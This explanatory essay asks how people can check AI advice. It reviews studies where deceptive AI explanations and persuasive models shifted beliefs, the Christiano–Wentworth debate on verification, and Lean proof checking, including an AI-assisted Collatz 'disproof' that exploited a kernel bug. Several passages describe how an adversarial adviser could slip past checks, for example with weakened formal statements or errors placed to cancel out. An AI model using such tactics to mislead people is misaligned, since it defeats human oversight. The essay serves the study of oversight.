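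Search results with quotations were the only aid that significantly raised people's accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the assistant was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Wikipedia claims (2023)* | | |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
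| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |
| *Gemini's sentences (2025)* | | |
| Sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

In both studies, material from sources helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because a quotation can settle a factual question, and a reader who hasn't seen the AI's verdict can draw a different conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may have been good even when the assistant misread them.

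The choice of quotations matters, though. The DeepMind study guaranteed that they were word for word, but not that they were relevant or complete, and the assistant that chose them was trying to get the answer right. An adviser who wanted a particular answer could choose only accurate quotations that supported it, as with the opening of the film review.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues ran more experiments with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly on the sentences that were hard for the assistant, and showing people the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

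The newest evidence suggests that the pattern in the 2023 figures still holds, even though GPT-3.5 is now a very old model and people have had years to get used to chatbots. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting factual errors, unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In one version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. Shi and colleagues hoped that seeing alternatives would help people recognise when the model's first choice was wrong. They showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not defer to that choice.

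The human verdict was the most common answer among three people. Help lowered its accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong and raised it by 7.3 percentage points on questions that Sonnet got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. A second method, in which Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions the model got wrong still fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

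Sometimes the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but one of its alternatives was right. In these cases, among participants who chose one of the three listed answers, only 11% chose the right one on a set of questions about deceptive AI, and 16% did on a set about values. Choosing at random would have given 33%. Participants didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. They found the case for the wrong answer more convincing, apparently for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first.

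Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between groups don't establish that the help caused the differences. The models also used web search when answering two of the eight sets of questions on their own, but had no web search when helping people. Still, the results point in the same direction as the earlier experiments, with much newer models and a wider range of tasks.

These results also fit a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues which, as Jain and colleagues describe it, found that people and AI together often do worse than one of them would alone. Teams were more likely to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task. Neither condition usually holds for a novice who needs an adviser.

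### Advisers who want to be believed

No one had instructed the LLMs described so far to mislead people about the answers they recommended. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that argued for the wrong answer. Its 589 participants rated news headlines on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

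*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the effect sizes. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. The model was GPT-3, which predates the first ChatGPT.

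Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly reflect people's initial ratings, since someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to lower their rating after an honest explanation of why it is false. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

The 2024 version also covered trivia. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, and this error is a reason for caution about the trivia results. The 2025 version reports only the results for headlines.

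People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But people were less convinced of false headlines when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict, even if it seemed to. Readers who couldn't check the facts could apparently still notice some arguments whose conclusions didn't follow, though this wouldn't protect them from a valid argument with a false premise.

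Technical language makes false premises harder to notice. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change because lyophilisation and chromatography give off carbon monoxide. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either produces significant emissions. A suspicious reader could look them up, confirm that vaccine makers use them, and come away more convinced. As with the lopsided mole in the dermatology study, the detail the reader checked is true but doesn't settle the question.

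Today's models are far more persuasive than GPT-3. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems and people argue for assigned positions on British policy in text chats, and measured how far the other person's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

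The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching against it.

Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted bad arguments better than good ones. It does show how much more persuasive an adviser can be by making more claims than a listener has time to check. So if a current model argued for a wrong answer, listeners might accept it more often than the earlier studies suggest. A current model will often make fewer mistakes too, so people will see fewer wrong answers, but they won't find them any easier to recognise.

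### Do people read the explanations at all?

When explanations don't help people judge AI advice, Fok and Weld attribute the failure to the explanations themselves. Another possible reason is that people don't think about the explanations. People can be persuaded by a reason that has no content. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, people at a photocopier let a stranger with a few pages to copy go ahead of them about as readily for "because I have to make copies" as for a real reason. When the favour was larger, the empty reason worked no better than none.

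In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied "cognitive forcing" to AI advice about food. Cognitive forcing means designing the system so that people have to think before they can rely on it, for instance by making them wait for the AI's advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people then accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

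The two diagnoses predict different results when people are made to attend closely. Suppose an experimenter offers a large reward for right answers, then gives some people an explanation that settles the question and gives others an explanation that doesn't.

| | Explanation settles the answer (a path drawn on a maze) | Explanation doesn't settle it (highlights in a film review) |
|---|---|---|
| If the main problem is inattention | People accept fewer wrong answers and as many right ones | The same |
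| If the main problem is that people can't verify | People accept fewer wrong answers and as many right ones | People accept fewer of both, or there is no change |

The diagnoses differ only in the right-hand column, and filling it in takes an experiment that measures how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The food study belongs in that column because a list of ingredients doesn't settle how nutritious a meal is. Acceptance of right and wrong advice fell together in that study, which favours Fok and Weld's diagnosis. A stricter test would reward people for reading the explanation closely and let them see the whole review only afterwards, because an attentive person who reads the entire review is doing the task alone.

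The maze experiments belong in the left-hand column, and they show that attention matters too. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze, overreliance fell. They theorize that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. On this view, accepting advice unchecked can be a reasonable choice, rather than a sign of laziness or gullibility, when checking takes as much effort as doing the task, as it does with the film review.

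An explanation that would settle the answer can still fail to help if checking it takes too much effort. In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the drawn path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). The directions contained the same information as the line, and anyone who followed them would have run into the wall. But overreliance was no lower than with no explanation.

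The researchers also made mistakes easier to spot by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The researchers could add the colour because they already knew where each mistake was. An adviser who has made an honest mistake doesn't know where it is, and a dishonest one would leave the colour out.

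## When is a solution easier to check than to find?

A path drawn through a maze is a *certificate*, meaning extra material supplied with an answer to make the answer quick to check. A certificate may let a listener judge an answer they could not have found, as the receipt did for the treasurer. Computer scientists have studied for more than fifty years which problems have certificates and how much work a certificate saves.

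### Certificates and NP

Suppose someone asks whether any of the numbers 17, 26, 35, 48, 59 and 64 add up to 100. If an adviser only says "yes", the listener may have to try up to 64 selections to check the answer. If the adviser says "yes, 17, 35 and 48", the listener can check it with two additions. With 200 numbers there would be more than 10^60 selections, but checking one would still take at most 199 additions. Computer scientists call this problem Subset Sum.

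NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate like this. More exactly, a problem is in NP if it has a checking procedure with these properties:

- The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube.
- If the right answer is "yes", the procedure accepts at least one certificate.
- If the right answer is "no", the procedure rejects every certificate.

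The last two properties are completeness and soundness with no chance of error. A listener who adds correctly will never accept a wrong "yes", however eloquent the adviser is.

The definition doesn't require "no" answers to be easy to check. If no selection adds up to 100, the adviser has no selection to show. Sometimes a short argument can still prove that the answer is "no". For instance, if every number on the list is even, no selection can add up to an odd number such as 101. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every "no" in Subset Sum, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

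An answer that has a certificate was not necessarily hard to find. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve without a certificate in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. If P = NP, every problem with quick certificates also has a fairly quick method of solution. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), still lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved. Even if P = NP, finding an answer might take far longer than checking it, because a question of length n might take n^10 steps to solve and only n steps to check.

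### How large is the gap for 3-SAT?

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables meets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The choice is the certificate, since a listener can test it against each condition in turn. Trying every choice can take 2^n attempts. Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

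OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m conditions:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the gap between checking and finding is smaller than ETH implied. But the exponent falls very slowly. If its hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the second factor is still 2^n with 65,536 variables, and the exponent is still three quarters of n with about 18 quintillion. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical 3-SAT programs already use.

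The refutation also doesn't apply to every problem in NP. According to Fortnow, the best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For 200 large numbers, finding a selection takes about 10^30 steps, while checking one takes at most 199 additions.

Still, the episode is a reason to be cautious about unproven gaps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons to believe that P ≠ NP, including that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed, with the caveat that this isn't mathematical evidence. People had also failed for decades to find an algorithm that would refute ETH, even though one existed.

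### A gap with a proof

For matrix multiplication, there is a proof that finding the answer takes more work than checking it. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. For grids with n rows and n columns, the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as n^2.25, with the exponent formalised so that a computer can check it. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have meant that finding the product took little more work than reading it (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

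Checking a product takes only about n² operations, using a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. An adviser claims that C is the product of A and B. The listener then does the following:

1. Choose a list r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
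4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Multiplying a grid by a single list takes only about n² steps, and the listener does this three times without ever calculating AB. If C is right, the results always match. Here is a case where it's wrong:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. If the random list is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the listener rejects C. If the list is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the listener misses the error. The listener catches the error with two of the four possible lists.

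The test misses an error at most half the time for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, some entry is off by a nonzero amount d. In that entry's row, the difference between the two results is d times one of the random digits, plus whatever the other digits contribute. Changing that one digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference by d, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the digit's two values.

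Five rounds with fresh random digits miss an error at most 1 time in 32, and twenty rounds miss one less than once in a million. If an adviser is right 60% of the time, passing five rounds raises the probability that the answer is right to about 98% or more. These bounds hold even if the adviser wants to deceive, as long as the adviser hands over C before the listener chooses the digits. An adviser who knew the digits in advance could place errors that cancel out.

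Freivalds' test is much more likely to catch a single error than the random check of the conference schedule, because each result combines a whole row of entries. If one of a million entries is wrong, a listener who recalculates one at random will almost certainly miss the error, while one round of Freivalds' test will catch it at least half the time.

The proved gap is modest, though. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, five rounds take at most about 1.5 billion multiplications, while the school method takes a trillion. But according to Maier, the proof guarantees only that any method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which here is 500 million. That is fewer than the five rounds may take, so the proof guarantees an advantage only for larger matrices. At this size, most of the listener's saving depends on how slow the known methods are.

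### Two answers that AI found and people checked

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If it's never zero, two points that are close enough together always land in different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, any two points land in different places, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

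Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map explicitly. Writing u for 1 + xy, it is:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy)\\ y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Someone checking the counterexample has to show that two different points land in the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term containing x or y vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both u and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the three coordinates are:

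- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The arithmetic with fractions shows that the map sends two points to the same place, but this isn't enough, because many maps do that. Squaring, for example, sends both 2 and −2 to 4. The checker must also work out nine derivatives and combine them into the determinant, where every term containing a variable cancels and leaves −2. This calculation requires some university mathematics or a computer algebra program.

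Random checking can help here too. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it differed from −2 anywhere, a checker who picked each coordinate at random from 1,800 whole numbers would get −2 at most 1% of the time.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero, while a typical polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 to adjust. Tao thinks this mismatch made brute force very unlikely to find the map. Yet Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed the counterexample by the day after its announcement, using a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

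People could check the map before they understood why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation and try to account for the terms in the formula. Tao describes a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards, but still finds part of it a "miracle".

Most mathematical results can't be checked as easily as a counterexample. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The others are general proofs, and a proof written for people can be very hard to check. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he has given up on fully understanding some famous proofs in his own field and trusts their authors and other readers instead.

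The second case concerns the origin of some numbers used in cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect much internet traffic. Each curve was derived from a number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until one produced a curve it knew how to break. In the best-known story, an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

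In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the certificate for each seed, which is only a clock time and a position. For the widely used curve P-256, the time is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and the position is 1,842. Anyone who can program can start drand48 with that time, divide its output into 20-byte blocks and compare the 1,842nd block with the published seed. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a new program to do this.

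A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and with 8,000 positions for each second, there are about 500 billion combinations. A seed has about 10^48 possible values, so a false theory of this kind would have almost no chance of matching even one seed. A computer can search 500 billion combinations, so the hard part was thinking of drand48 and the clock.

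The certificate shows where the seeds came from, but not that the curves have no backdoor. About half of the seeds that met the known criteria never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda couldn't find out why. Valsorda needed a further argument to rule out the main suspected technique. Someone free to pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates would have had about a billion choices, far fewer than the 10^21 or so that the suspected technique used. Following this argument takes more knowledge than comparing two blocks of numbers.

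### Which everyday tasks are easier to check?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, applies the same idea to tasks outside mathematics. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can claim that a diet of bison and broccoli would benefit most people, but finding out whether it does would take years.

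Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with good tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. An expert can therefore do some of the judging for a novice in advance. The novice then relies on whoever wrote the key or tests, who may have no connection with the adviser.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. One condition is that the check closely tracks the quality of the solution. This condition can easily fail, even in one of Wei's own examples. Wei writes that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson who checks that photographs load cannot see whether the site is leaking passwords.

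### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking is easier than finding. In an online exchange with Paul Christiano, Wentworth pointed out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a gap between finding and checking within NP would be little evidence about problems outside it. Wentworth's counterexample was writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

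The counterexample is correct, but it compares two different tasks. The writer can choose an easy program, while the checker must handle any program submitted. Christiano replied that the checker can choose too, by sending back any program that doesn't obviously stop, just as someone who asks for a tall pile of sand and gets a borderline one can ask for a taller one.

For a novice, this amounts to accepting only answers that come with a certificate. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time and can give a checkable certificate for 40% of the right answers, while 1% of the wrong answers come with a false certificate that passes the check. A listener who rejects everything without a certificate can be 98% sure of each answer they accept, but loses most of the right answers. That loss is acceptable when another answer would do equally well, but it's serious for a patient who needs a particular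 illness diagnosed, even if the diagnosis is hard to verify.

Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for solutions that seem clear but are wrong. This objection is strong when the adviser can keep trying. If each wrong answer has a 2% chance of getting past the listener, and the adviser can submit fifty different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. With twenty rounds of Freivalds' test on each answer, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000. So Christiano's policy works against an adversary if the listener can make the error rate tiny through independent checks. Rereading a persuasive argument twenty times doesn't do this, since the same trick may work every time.

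Wentworth also argued that checking gets harder when a claim covers every case, as "this software is secure" does. Reviewers can catch some errors in a scientific paper, but few would guarantee that it has none. Christiano accepted that it's much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. But he argued that a correct report of a particular vulnerability is usually easy to confirm, and that other AI systems could look for vulnerabilities and report them.

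The two of them are partly talking about different claims:

| Claim | Answer alone | Answer with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| "This program has a flaw" | The listener has to look for the flaw | The listener runs the program on an input that makes it fail |
| "This program has no flaws" | The listener has to rule out a failure on every input | The listener has to check a proof that covers every input |

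Christiano is right about the top row. A demonstrated attack can convince someone who could never have devised it that the software has a flaw, and a counterexample can likewise convince them that a mathematical conjecture is false. But someone who wants to use the software needs to know that it has no flaws, which is the bottom row, and fixing each reported flaw doesn't establish that.

A lack of reported flaws is stronger evidence that there are none when the search was better. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a program has a serious flaw. If a reviewer who would find such a flaw 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If the reviewer would find it 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 37.5%. A novice may not know which kind of reviewer checked the program.

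A person can check some claims about all cases with little work, so Wentworth goes too far if the objection is that nobody can. "C contains no wrong entries" is a claim about every entry in a matrix, and Freivalds' test checks it without examining them one by one. "The determinant is −2 everywhere" covers infinitely many points, and it can be checked too. These checks work because the claims have a mathematical structure that ordinary software and investment advice rarely have.

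Christiano thought delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad answer. A 30% chance can deter a dishonest adviser if the penalty is more than about 2.3 times what the adviser would gain by getting away with it. But the penalty doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and a 30% chance of catching them isn't enough if a single undetected error would be a disaster.

Christiano then asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. This is a fair point about casual observation, but Christiano answered that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and can use cases where the truth can be established independently. For example, if Alice reports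 a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system.

This reply is the better one because it makes the disagreement testable. Christiano had looked at some entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking code with hidden faults, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the faults once someone pointed them out. These few examples favour Christiano, but they came from human contestants. Wentworth countered that juries are unreliable. This is weak evidence, since a jury can go wrong when neither lawyer has the crucial fact.

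### Buyers who don't know what to check

For a novice, Wentworth's most serious objection is that it's hard to know what to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that most household goods, inspected closely, have faults that buyers would have paid to avoid. The buyers didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers had little reason to fix the faults. Wentworth expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

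A comment on the post describes a hypothetical AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best choice by the buyer's own long-term values. Even if every step follows, the buyer can't tell whether the proof starts from the right assumptions about those values. A certificate confirms only the claim it was made for. Freivalds' test, for example, checks whether C is the product of A and B, but not whether A and B contain the right data.

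Another commenter objects that a purchase can be worthwhile without being the best possible. A buyer with an hour to spend only needs to know that the refrigerator will keep food cold at a reasonable price, and most of that is easy to check. This objection works when the buyer can see most of what matters, but it fails when the important property is hidden, such as a fire risk.

Wentworth says that the claim about household goods is testable but that testing it would take a lot of work, because someone would have to investigate many products in depth. Until someone does, the examples show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

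In software, choosing the right check can take a lot of work. A customer who pays a contractor for part of an app wants code that does the right thing and has no security holes. Tools can prove such properties, but the customer first has to state them precisely. According to the comment about the refrigerator, this can take as much work as writing the code, even for a customer who knows exactly what the app should do.

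## What does a computer-checked proof tell someone who cannot follow it?

Proof assistants, which check proofs written in a formal language, can give someone good reason to believe a theorem even if they can't follow any of the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the one mathematicians use most. This is a very small Lean theorem:

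```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, which means that n + n is even for every natural number n. The rest is the proof. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof supplies n as r, and `rfl` confirms that n + n equals itself.

A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms and rules or from theorems it has already checked. It checks the much longer proof of a hard theorem in the same way. People or AI systems can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, even for claims about infinitely many cases.

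The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. Someone still has to read the statement and every definition it relies on to confirm that it matches the claim in ordinary language. If a library defined a number as even whenever it equals some number r, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even.

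### Statements that mean less than they seem to

The extreme value theorem concerns continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps. According to the theorem, such a function reaches a highest value somewhere on any interval that includes its endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show how a small change can empty it of content. In simplified form, the intended statement and the altered one are:

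$$\exists x\,\forall y\; f(y)\le f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall y\,\exists x\; f(y)\le f(x)$$

Lean accepts proofs of both the intended statement and the altered one. The intended statement means that at some point x the function is at least as high as it is anywhere else. The altered one means that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y. This is trivially true, even for functions with no highest value, because x can be y itself.

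Proof checking exposes a mistake that makes a statement false, but not one that makes it weaker, so the first kind is less dangerous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version covering all natural numbers fails, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

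Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one AI system's translations of graduate-level statements into Lean changed the meaning. They then built a test set of deliberately altered statements. Trying to prove each statement caught 41% of the altered ones, and asking an LLM to compare the two versions caught 63%. Their own method, which tests whether the formal statement has the consequences it should have, caught about 90%. Each method wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful statements.

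Mistakes also get past human experts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a project led by Google DeepMind that has collected 7,559 Lean statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but the project has still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

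Three in 100 is reassuring if the mistakes are honest. But an adviser who wanted to mislead a novice could write a weak statement every time, and the novice would see only that Lean had accepted the proof. The novice is much safer if someone else wrote the statement beforehand. The DeepMind collection already contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture, so people could check the 2026 counterexample against it. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, also used the collection's statement, with minor technical changes.

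The Lean manual recommends a similar precaution for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

### The AI proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Buzzard's post confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

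This is weaker evidence for formal proof than it may seem. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake was more likely than not to occur in manuscripts without code even if Lean made no difference. A better reason to expect Lean to catch a sign error is that a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the step before it.

A novice also can't assume that a paper's Lean code covers its main result. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, or roughly one in eight, have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.

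Two much larger projects formalised theorems that mathematicians already accepted. In September, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows a 1995 account of the original argument (Xena's *FLT*, 2026). AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Nobody could read 13 million lines carefully, but the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

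In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The earlier published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed errors, most of them minor, that expert readers of the published arguments had missed.

But the statement of this theorem is much harder to check than Fermat's. It lists every family of simple groups, along with 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, and its definitions take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

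A proof that Lean accepts is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is poorer evidence against a definition that is too broad, because the theorem would then be weaker, as with the altered extreme value theorem, and Lean could still accept a proof.

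Experts are especially useful when the definitions are in question. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A novice can rely on a checker for the steps, but may need experts to judge whether the mathematical object deserves to be called a quantum Yang–Mills theory, because a checker can't determine that. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

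### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

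Using two checkers is a good defence against accidental errors, since both are unlikely to fail on the same proof. The defence is weaker against someone who looks for a proof that will fool both. Kumar believes the overlap was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report, and Lean now comes with several more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the software that runs it. It also assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent.

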